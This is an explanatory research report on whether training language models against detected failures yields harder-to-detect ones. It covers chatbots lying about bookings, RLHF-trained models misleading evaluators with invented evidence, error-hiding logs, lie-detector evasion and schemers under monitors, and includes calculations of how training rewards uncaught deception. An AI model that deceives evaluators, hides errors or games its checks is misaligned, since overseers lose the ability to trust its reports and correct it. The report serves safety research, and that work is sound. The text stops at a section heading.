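# Evidence that training against detected failures yields harder-to-detect failures

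## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on the approval of simulated customers, and it learned to report failed bookings as successful. When they repeated the training with a filter that removed such lies, the chatbot learned to steer customers away from booking instead. They remark that the second behavior "seems harder to detect".

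The case illustrates a general claim about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When developers train a model against misbehavior they have found, it may still misbehave in ways they no longer find. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the classic short version in *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favors aligned thoughts and partly favors unaligned ones that are harder to detect. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI made a similar point about scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. OpenAI wrote that training may eliminate scheming or may teach the model to conceal it better, and that "both outcomes look the same from the outside".

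Neither statement gives proportions, and much of the disagreement is about them. The weak reading is that training against detected failures can yield harder-to-detect ones, and one clear case would establish it. The strong reading is that this is the usual result, or that it does enough harm to outweigh the benefits of correction. Establishing the strong reading would take many cases and careful counting.

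### How developers catch a failure and train against it

Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. Developers therefore need a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. A detected failure is unwanted behavior that a human, an automated judge or a test has caught and that developers then train against.

The most familiar signal comes from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect human preferences between its answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The first model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the common Bradley-Terry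 formula, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)), where R_A and R_B are the two scores, so if A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance is about 73%.

According to Lambert, the reward is at best a proxy for the real objective, so developers restrain the optimization, usually with a KL penalty. Training then maximizes R − β·D_KL, where R is the reward, D_KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

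Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three easily confused rewards. The first is correctness, which developers want but which can take several experts with no time limit to establish. The second is the judgment of individual people under time pressure, which is more practical to collect. The third is the output of a reward model, which imitates those judgments automatically and is easier still to obtain. The language model is trained on this third reward. If hurried raters tend to approve a confident wrong answer, a reward model fitted to their choices will probably give it a high score too. Scoring well on the training reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

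Human raters cannot read everything, so developers also use automated judges, which are language models instructed to look for harm or cheating in a transcript. The booking filter was one of these. Automated judges vary a good deal in quality. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), open-source models were much worse than proprietary ones at catching misbehavior consistently without raising too many false alarms.

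A probe is a small classifier that sorts a model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes as the model processes text, into categories such as lies and honest answers. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built theirs by fitting a logistic regression to activations from the middle layer at the end of each response, using 5% of their examples, for which they knew the truth. The probe gives each answer a score, and the developer chooses the score at which an answer counts as a lie. Lowering that threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. When Cundy and Gleave raised the share of honest answers flagged from zero to 25%, the share of lies caught rose from about 35% to 99.8%.

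Those figures come from one dataset and one kind of lie. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on the reasoning versions of those larger models. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) concludes that kinds of deception differ enough that developers should match probes to specific threats.

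Once a check has caught a failure, developers can give that output a low reward or drop the conversation from the training data. They can also fine-tune the model on examples of what it should have done.

### Four outcomes of a correction

If the check finds nothing after the correction, the most hopeful explanation is removal, meaning that the correction has ended the failure, including where nobody checked. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reported a result close to this at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They trained a model on conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas, and it then did better on tests of its own conduct in such dilemmas and on a separate, broader assessment.

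Disguise means the same failure persists in a form that passes the check. For example, Wen and colleagues describe a program that is still partly wrong but passes every test its evaluator thinks to write.

In substitution, a less visible failure replaces the corrected one, as when the chatbot stops lying about bookings but starts discouraging people from making them.

Narrowing means the failure persists only in situations the correction did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained a model on scenarios built like their own test, which gives a model an unethical way to reach its goal. The model misbehaved less on the test, but its results on separate automated audits did not improve.

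How researchers describe the failure partly determines which of these outcomes a result counts as. Steering customers away is a substitution if the failure is "false statements about bookings", but a disguise if the failure is "manipulating customers to avoid a bad rating". Researchers should therefore choose the description before they look at the results. A single correction can also produce a mixture, ending most instances of a failure and disguising a few.

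### Failures, catch rate and undetected failures

People who say that training "made failures harder to detect" may have any of three quantities in mind: how many failures remain, what share of them the check catches (the catch rate), and how many get past it (the undetected failures). These can move in different directions. Take a model that answers the same set of questions before and after a correction:

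| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 30 |
| Caught by the check | 80 | 6 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Undetected failures | 20 | 24 |

Failures have fallen by 70%, but undetected failures have risen from 20 to 24. A developer who sees only the failures that the check catches will believe that failures have fallen by more than 92%, from 80 to 6. The model is now slightly worse for someone who can discard every flagged answer and much better for someone who has no check.

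The number of undetected failures is N × (1 − c), where N is the total number of failures and c is the catch rate. If 30 failures remain, the number undetected stays below the original 20 only if the catch rate stays above one third.

The catch rate can fall without any failure becoming harder to detect. If training had deleted the 80 caught failures and left the other 20 unchanged, the catch rate would have dropped from 80% to zero. But deletion alone could not have produced the 24 undetected failures in the table, because at least four of them must be new or newly hidden. Wen and colleagues guard against much of this problem by comparing human mistakes only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

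The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in two groups of papers. Wen and colleagues treat "this answer is correct" as the positive verdict, so a false positive is a wrong answer that a human accepted. Cundy and Gleave treat "this answer is deceptive" as the positive verdict, so a false positive is an honest answer that the detector flagged. Only in the first sense does a high false positive rate mean that the check is missing failures.

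The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judge correct. It equals 100% minus the catch rate, so in the table it rises from 20% to 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of honest outputs that a detector wrongly flags, and it can't be calculated from the table.

### What a convincing study needs

The first requirement is a ground truth independent of the check used in training, because that check can't count the failures it misses. For reading questions, Wen and colleagues had answer keys established by groups of untimed readers. For programming problems, they had an average of 34 tests each, while the training reward used only the two simplest. Cundy and Gleave counted a response as deceptive only if it contradicted information given earlier in the conversation, but they still used a language model to classify the trained models' answers, and it agreed with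 human labels 91% of the time. The evidence from Williams and colleagues is weaker on this point because GPT-4o-mini both filtered the training conversations and later scored most of the individual behaviors, though with different instructions.

A study also needs measurements before and after the correction, and a comparison model that went through the same training without the correction, because other things change during training. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models became more aware of being tested after training against scheming, but this also happened after ordinary reinforcement learning for capability. A researcher who looked only at the first result could easily have attributed the whole increase to the anti-scheming training.

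Few studies both train against a detected failure and measure the same model before and after. Williams and colleagues compared training with and without a filter, but they did not take the chatbot that had learned to lie and correct it. Their result concerns what a model learns when a filter is present from the start, which may differ from what happens to a habit it already has. Wen and colleagues measured the same models before and after RLHF, but that training optimized for approval in general and did not target a failure that someone had detected.

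The last requirement is a held-out test, one that neither supplied the training signal nor resembles the training data. OpenAI and Apollo used 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that different researchers had built independently using different methods. A check is much less useful as a test once developers train on it, so they have to choose which checks to use in training and which to reserve for testing. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes this point, though it tentatively favors using such checks more in training ("CoT" is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Cundy and Gleave also recommend extra monitoring that isn't used to label the training data.

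With all of these in place, the four outcomes come apart:

| Outcome | Failures the check catches | True failures in the situations covered by training | True failures in held-out situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Disguise | Fall | Persist in another form | Usually persist |
| Substitution | Fall | The old failure falls and another rises | Depends on how far the new failure spreads |
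| Narrowing | Fall | Fall | Persist |

Removal is the hardest of the four to establish because it is a claim about every situation, including those nobody has tried. Researchers can only make it more plausible by searching more widely. By contrast, a handful of wrong programs that pass an evaluator's tests can demonstrate disguise, if the model did not write such programs before.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the search less reliable. A model took more covert actions when OpenAI and Apollo deleted remarks about being tested from its written reasoning, and fewer when they inserted such remarks. If a held-out test looks like a test, a model may therefore behave well on it but not in ordinary use.

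A correction may also wear off. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes a way to test for this using model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault to study it. The researchers first train the fault away. They then train the model further, either on the data that originally induced the fault or on ordinary reasoning data, and check whether the fault returns. If it returns after training on the reasoning data alone, the correction had suppressed the fault without removing it.

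## Why correction can remove a failure or hide it

After a correction, a check may catch a smaller share of failures for two reasons. One is selection, in which correction removes the visible failures faster than the rest, so what remains is mostly what the check was always bad at catching. The other, and the only one that hides failures, is adaptation, in which training makes outputs more likely because they pass the check, and the model begins to produce failures that it rarely or never produced before.

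### Selection

Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes on a fixed set of questions, and a check catches 90% of the 80 that are easy to spot and 10% of the 20 that are hard to spot. Training against the caught mistakes then removes 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and developers repeat the process.

| | Before | After one correction | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy failures | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |
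| Hard failures | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| All failures | 100 | 26 | 17 |
| Caught by the check | 74 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Catch rate | 74% | 35% | 14% |
| Undetected failures | 26 | 17 | 14.7 |

One correction cuts the catch rate by more than half, but it also reduces undetected failures from 26 to 17. The check still finds 90% of the easy mistakes and 10% of the hard ones, so no single mistake has become harder to catch. Further corrections achieve little because the check finds so few hard mistakes to train on.

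Selection only removes failures, so it can't explain a rise in undetected failures on the same questions. A fall is less informative, because adaptation may have added a few undetected failures while selection removed more.

The example is also rather pessimistic about what a model learns from being corrected. If training on easy mistakes also halved the hard ones, 18 mistakes would remain and fewer than 10 would go undetected. The catch rate would still drop, to 46%.

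*When should we train against a scheming monitor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies selection to whole models. It sorts the models that a training process might produce into aligned models, weak schemers that a monitor can catch, and strong schemers that it can't. Deleting mistakes leaves correct answers, but ruling out weak schemers leaves strong schemers as well as aligned models. The post's example puts weak schemers at 60% and strong schemers at no more than 10%, which leaves at least 30% for aligned models. If training rules out the weak schemers and does nothing else, the developer still ends up with one of the other two kinds, so both become more likely. The chance of an aligned model rises from 30% to 75%, and the chance of a strong schemer rises from 10% to 25%.

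To keep the chance of a strong schemer from rising, training must also raise the odds of getting an aligned model rather than a strong schemer. The post calls the factor of increase R and shows that it must be at least 1 + P(weak)/P(aligned), which is 3 in the example. Nobody has a good way of measuring R, but the formula still implies, counterintuitively, that developers should be more reluctant to train on a monitor if it catches a large share of their model versions.

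Developers can use the same detector for selection or for adaptation. Matt MacDermott's essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a toy case in which 90% of the available training methods produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If developers discard every model that fails and try another method, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, because 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass out of every 100. They would need between five and six attempts on average to get a model that passes.

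If developers instead penalize the model during training for failing the test, MacDermott expects the chance to stay near 10%. He assumes that every misaligned model that fails is similar to an equally misaligned model that passes, and that training will turn the first into the second. The 50% follows from the setup, but he acknowledges that the 10% is an intuition about the path training takes. A commenter on the essay pointed out that discarding models also helps less if the methods tend to succeed or fail together.

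### What training rewards

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The rewards in Cundy and Gleave's experiment illustrate how this works for a lie detector: 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for a lie that the detector misses and −1 for a lie that it catches. The uncaught lie earns the most because Cundy and Gleave assume that cheap, hurried raters prefer a lie they don't recognize to an unwelcome truth.

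If the detector catches a lie with probability d, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns an average of 2(1 − d) − d, or 2 − 3d, points. This exceeds the 1 point for telling the truth only if d is below 1/3. If the detector catches 90% of lies, the average is −0.7, much less than the model would earn by telling the truth.

However, the detector may reliably miss some lies, perhaps because of their wording. A model that learns to produce only those lies earns 2 every time, however good the detector is on average. Harsher penalties don't change this. If a caught lie lost the model 10 points, lying indiscriminately would score better than telling the truth only when the detector caught fewer than one lie in twelve, but an uncaught lie would still earn 2 and the truth 1.

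Training can make a model more likely to tell lies that a detector misses, even if the model has no intention to deceive and no knowledge of the detector. In the form of reinforcement learning that Cundy and Gleave used, the model writes several answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model writes seven truthful answers, each with a reward of 1, and one lie that the detector misses, with a reward of 2. The average reward is 1.125, so the lie scores 0.875 above average and each truthful answer scores 0.125 below. Training then makes the lie more likely and the truthful answers less likely. If the detector had caught the lie, its reward would have been -1 and the average 0.75, so training would have favored the truthful answers.

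### How far the incentive goes

With the KL penalty included, the objective is R − β·D_KL, and it is possible to calculate exactly where training would end up if it ran to perfection. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and π(y) for its probability after training. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, which requires R(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

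π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

An uncaught lie earns one point more than the truth, so training multiplies the odds of an uncaught lie against the truth by exp(1/β). This factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

Consider a reference model that gives truthful answers 90% of the time and lies 10% of the time, with a detector that catches nine lies in ten:

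| | Truthful answers | Caught lies | Uncaught lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Optimum at β = 10 | 91.4% | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 95.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.4% | almost none | 99.6% |

At β = 10, training changes little. At β = 1, total lies fall from 10% to 4.2% of answers, but uncaught lies nearly triple. At β = 0.1, almost every answer is an uncaught lie, and the detector no longer flags any lies. Uncaught lies outnumber truthful answers when β is below about 0.22.

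A better detector makes little difference to the last row. If it caught 99% of the reference model's lies, uncaught lies would make up only 0.1% of answers at the start but still 96% of answers at the optimum.

The formula describes what the training objective favors, but finite training may never reach that point, so the formula is a poor guide to what a particular run will produce. Training can only reinforce answers that the model actually writes. If an uncaught lie turns up once in a thousand answers, a run that samples 100,000 answers will reinforce about a hundred of them early on. If it turns up once in ten million, the run will probably never sample one. The reward model may also have seen too few uncaught lies to learn to score them highly. Cundy and Gleave suggest this is why they obtained mostly honest models at β = 0.1 with a sensitive detector.

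### When the rater sees only part of the work

A human rater can play the same role as the lie detector. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF in which the rater doesn't see everything the model does. In its main example, an assistant is supposed to install software, and the rater reads only the log. The assistant can run the installation normally, skip it, or run it but keep error messages out of the log.

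When the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or concealed a failure. Lang and colleagues use p_hide for the probability the rater assigns to concealment. If p_hide is low enough, a log that omits the installation is rated higher than one that shows an error, so the best strategy under those ratings is to suppress errors. In a small simulation, the learned strategy switched from hiding errors to normal installation exactly where they had calculated it would.

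Their general theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The rater forms a belief about what happened from what is visible, and prefers whichever option has the higher expected value under that belief. The choices are noisy in the way that the Bradley-Terry formula describes.
- The same events always produce the same observations.
- The developer has unlimited comparisons, but trains as if the rater had seen everything.
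- The rater's belief doesn't take account of the strategy that the model has learned.

Under these assumptions, RLHF favors whatever looks best to the rater. If the strategy that looks best isn't the best one, and the best one doesn't look best, then by the theorem the strategy that looks best must show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification", or both, compared with the best strategy. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the model's work by more, and the work looks better as a result. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the work by less, but the work itself is worse. For example, an assistant might fill the log with detail nobody wants in order to prove that it did the job.

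Let J be a strategy's average true value and J_obs the average value the rater sees. The gap J_obs − J equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. Compared with the best strategy, the one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its gap is larger. This requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher J_obs meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower J meets the definition of overjustification.

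This notion of deception doesn't require the model to state a falsehood or to intend anything. Co-author Scott Emmons explained in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that they wanted to capture two parts of a philosophical definition: causing false beliefs, and doing so in pursuit of something other than the truth. The overestimation represents the false belief, and the better rating is what is pursued instead of the truth.

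More suspicious raters don't necessarily solve the problem. In one simulated case with p_hide at 0.9, ordinary RLHF produced no deceptive inflation but did produce overjustification. Lang and colleagues also gave the learning algorithm information about what the rater could see and believed, and it then found the strategy that was actually best in three of four cases. In the fourth case, successful installations looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the algorithm couldn't learn from the ratings how much the rater would mind the suppression.

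The theorem shows that ordinary, well-meant feedback creates an incentive to mislead, even when the learning algorithm has no fault. But it compares two finished strategies and doesn't describe how a model changes during training. It also doesn't establish how large the effect is, or whether a model that starts out reporting its errors will learn to hide them before it learns to avoid them.

### Yudkowsky's argument

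Yudkowsky's argument about detectors of unaligned thoughts, first published in 2022, reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. Training against such a detector lowers its reading, either by changing the thought or by breaking the connection between the thought and the reading. Both earn the same reward, so training pushes toward both. In the version that MIRI hosts, he adds that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". The developer may fail to fix the fault and also lose the ability to detect it.

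He also describes human raters' errors as regular and predictable. The reward model learns these errors too, so collecting more ratings makes it reproduce them more accurately. The same happens in Lang and colleagues' model, where unlimited comparisons teach the system exactly how things look to the rater.

Yudkowsky is writing about systems much more capable than people. John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that the problem also affects weak systems, because people systematically overlook some things and RLHF will favor whatever they overlook. His example is a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself in front of a ball so that it looked to a human observer as if it were grasping the ball. Wentworth describes RLHF as "selecting" for such behavior, but in this report's terms it is adaptation, because training produced the misleading pose.

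The main reply to these arguments concerns how much of the push goes each way.

### Why honesty may be easier to learn

Telling the truth is a single habit that earns a steady reward on every question. Lying selectively requires the model to learn which lies the check misses, possibly separately for each kind of question. Until then, most of its lies earn −1. With the rewards above, lying as a general habit earns more than honesty only if the check catches fewer than a third of the lies the model tells. If reinforcing one successful lie also makes the model tell other lies that are easier to catch, the penalties for those will push it back toward honesty.

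*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* develops this reply. It argues that if checks are strong and diverse, training may have difficulty reaching the few misbehaviors that escape all of them, even though these exist and would score well. It adds that today's models already behave well in most contexts, so training starts close to honesty. The essay also credits Josh Levy with the observation that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning but not its actions makes concealment the easy option, because the model only has to change what it writes in its reasoning. If the monitor also checked the actions, doing the task properly might be easier than hiding misbehavior.

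In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda says he doesn't know whether training on a model's internals would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. The CoT essay quotes him as saying that all training of this kind optimizes some stand-in for good behavior, so the useful question is which stand-ins remain reliable under training.

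### What decides between them

The outcome depends largely on whether the task still rewards the failure when nobody catches it. If an uncaught lie earned 1 point, the same as the truth, the factor exp(1/β) would become exp(0), which is 1, and training would not favor the lie over the truth. *Why "training against scheming" is hard* uses this distinction to separate easy corrections from difficult ones. Little pushes a model to be harmful or to reveal trade secrets, so training against those faults is relatively easy. Scheming is more difficult to correct, according to the post, because developers keep training models to achieve harder goals, and scheming can help achieve them.

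Overlap in what the checks miss also matters. Two checks that each miss 10% of lies will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same lies. The calculation at β = 0.1 suggests that even a 1% miss rate wouldn't remove the incentive. The lower rate does make training less likely to sample an uncaught lie, but more sampling, longer training and a more accurate reward model all weaken that protection.

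A strong KL penalty helps if the reference model is honest, and preserves the dishonesty if it isn't. Steven Byrnes, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, sees a dilemma for models that keep learning after release. If training against a fixed judge is powerful, the model will learn to fool the judge. If it is weak, it will eventually fail to correct a model that other training has moved away from good behavior. The essay expresses hope that regular correction can keep the drift within bounds, but doesn't demonstrate this over a long period.

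The essay suggests that developers use an automated judge to describe the misbehavior in general terms, then derive a principle from the description and train the model to follow it, instead of penalizing the output they caught. This should cover some variants that the check would have missed. The author thinks this is less likely than a simple penalty to produce concealment, which is plausible because the training signal no longer depends only on whether the check fires. But if another automated judge scores how well the model follows the principle, that judge also has blind spots.

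## Experiments with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested these arguments with human evaluators. They measured how often evaluators accepted a language model's wrong answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF on two tasks. The rate rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, although the model barely improved at the tasks. Other researchers have since found serious flaws in the training for one task, so the other now provides the better evidence.

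### The tasks and the training

One task used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues kept only two of the four options for each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. In the other task, the model had to write Python programs to solve algorithmic problems from the APPS dataset.

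The three rewards that the paper distinguishes took these forms:

| | Reading | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | Choosing the option that untimed readers had settled on | Passing every test for the problem |
| Human judgment | An evaluator's verdict within 3 minutes | An evaluator's verdict within 10 minutes |
| Training reward | A reward model's score | Passing the two simplest tests |

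For the reading task, they ran the training twice with different reward models. One was task-specific and was trained on people's verdicts on arguments written by humans and by GPT-4. The other was a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and choose between two models' answers.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they used a simple rule to imitate evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on simple tests of their own, writing 2.4 per program on average. The rule therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63) and higher than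 the correlation between true correctness and the verdicts (0.49).

Both starting models were small, with about seven billion parameters each. Llama-2-7B had first been trained to imitate sample answers and arguments, and Deepseek-Coder-7B had been trained on correct programs.

### The evaluators

For reading, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. For programming, they hired 10 computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had started with 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, and after a practice round dropped those who did badly, agreed with everything, cheated or were careless.

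Evaluators judging reading-comprehension answers had the passage, and those judging programs could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and none saw the same question twice. Each task used 250 questions.

Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programming, pay also depended on confidence. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, a wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would make $5 on average by guessing with full confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. The pay scheme was the same before and after RLHF, so it can't easily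 explain why the verdicts became less accurate.

### What changed after RLHF

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Rise in false acceptance | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |

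Approval, the share of all answers that evaluators judged correct, rose in all three setups, but true correctness hardly changed. Evaluators accepted wrong programs about 60% more often than before.

The false acceptance rates cover only the roughly 100 of 250 questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so selection can't explain the rise. This report classes the outcome as disguise because the trained model gave different wrong answers to the same questions and evaluators accepted them more often.

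The reading evaluators weren't very accurate even before RLHF. They were wrong 41 to 43% of the time, and random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so three minutes is enough for about a fifth of it. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate was above 50%.

### How the wrong answers became more convincing

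Wen and colleagues used the reasons evaluators gave for their verdicts to work out what had changed after RLHF. Before RLHF, many wrong answers to reading questions were easy to spot. An argument for one option might end up supporting the other, or rely on irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their errors of causal reasoning were subtler.

Both models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more plausible. For a question about how open-access publishing affects publishers, the trained model invented statistics about the benefits to national economies. An evaluator agreed with the wrong answer and gave the statistics as a reason. The trained model was also better at picking real quotations from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, so an evaluator who looked them up would find them there.

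The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though training had never used those tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code) and more complicated branching, and evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests. Many evaluators began by looking for code likely to crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it.

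Some of the wrong programs may have been real improvements, because a program that passes the simple tests but fails the difficult ones counts as wrong here, just like one that never works. In one published example, the starting model's program passed none of the problem's full set of tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. In two others, the trained model's program looked better but was worse. It passed all of the evaluators' own tests, but the share of the full set passed fell from about 58% to 26.8% in one case and 32.6% in the other.

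### Checks and a control

Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on outputs from before and after RLHF, to check whether a few gullible people had produced the average increases. The rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. Chance alone would rarely produce average increases this large (p = 0.003 for both reading setups and 0.049 for programming). The programming result is only just significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, because it comes from ten people.

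Evaluators didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's work either. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes for both models. Those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

The most informative check was a control that used true correctness as the training reward, so a model was rewarded only for choosing the right option or writing a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, and on a sample of 160 questions false acceptance rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that errors in the training reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

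The control is more convincing for the programming task, where evaluators also became better at judging how far to trust their own verdicts. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so the model was not rewarded for better arguments. Evaluators often found its arguments unconvincing and answered "unsure", which counts as not accepting the answer. Poor arguments therefore explain part of the low false acceptance rate in the reading task.

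### How closely the experiment fits the claim

In the reading task, people's approval and disapproval shaped the reward, so training discouraged the kinds of argument that people tend to reject. This process is much looser than a developer correcting a list of known errors. Nobody in this experiment found a particular fault and tried to train it away, and training would probably have gone the same way if nobody had ever noticed a specific failure.

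The programming experiment matches the claim more closely. A program that failed either of the two simplest tests received no reward, so training penalized failures that a check had caught. A wrong program that passed both tests received the same reward as a correct one, but a small model may almost never write a correct program for a difficult problem. In that case, training can reinforce only the wrong programs that pass.

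The two-test reward also made this result easier to get. Wen and colleagues chose it because evaluators rely on simple tests, and then showed that programs written by the trained model got past such evaluators. This setup fairly represents a developer whose training check and final check have the same weakness. A developer who tested programs thoroughly during training would be closer to the control, where the effect was much smaller.

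The time limits may also have enlarged the rise in false acceptance. With an hour for each answer, evaluators would presumably catch more of the invented quotations and faulty programs. Wen and colleagues reply that companies often collect feedback from anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on an answer. They did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so the experiment can't show how much more time or skill would help.

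### Flaws in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the experiment and report their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Carroll was also one of the researchers behind the booking chatbot. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but challenge the evidence that ordinary RLHF had this effect in the experiment.

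They reran the training on the reading task with the general reward and, as in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

The reason was in the code, which cut each passage off after 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 86 to 88% of them as insufficient. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The original paper mentions neither limitation.

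A model in this position can do little except guess and make the guess sound good. It may have invented so much evidence because it hadn't seen the relevant part of the passage. But correctness improved in the control, so if the control used the same shortened passages, the model could still learn to answer somewhat more accurately.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full passage available to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

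They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their own results don't support so strong a claim. In a further run, they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept Llama 3.1 and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the older model or the original instructions must have contributed to the earlier fall. This run also doesn't rule out that the model became more persuasive, because accuracy would stay near chance if the model learned only to persuade.

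In the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that they meant the reward models to be flawed. They argue that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that hurried raters can't check a long article either. This is a reasonable defense of studying flawed rewards, but the raters in their own study had the passage and three minutes to search it, so the reward models had much less information than the people they stood in for. One commenter points out that the paper presented its setup as standard practice.

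Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. Nobody knows whether evaluators would find the remaining wrong answers of the 72% model more convincing than those of the model it started from. A rough calculation shows how much this would matter. It applies the false acceptance rates from the original study, with the general reward, to both versions of the training:

| | Wrong answers per 100 | False acceptance rate | Undetected wrong answers |
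|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before | 48 | 46.7% | 22 |
| Original, after | 50 | 70.2% | 35 |
| Full passages, before | 51 | 46.7% (assumed) | 24 |
| Full passages, after | 28 | 70.2% (assumed) | 20 |

In the original experiment, undetected errors rise by more than half. With full passages they fall, even if we pessimistically assume that wrong answers become more convincing by the same amount as in the original. Evaluators would have to accept about 85% of wrong answers before undetected errors increased.

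The critique weakens the programming result less. The training code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training, and they write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect. The programming reward also came from running the program, so it was at least connected to correctness.

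### Stronger models

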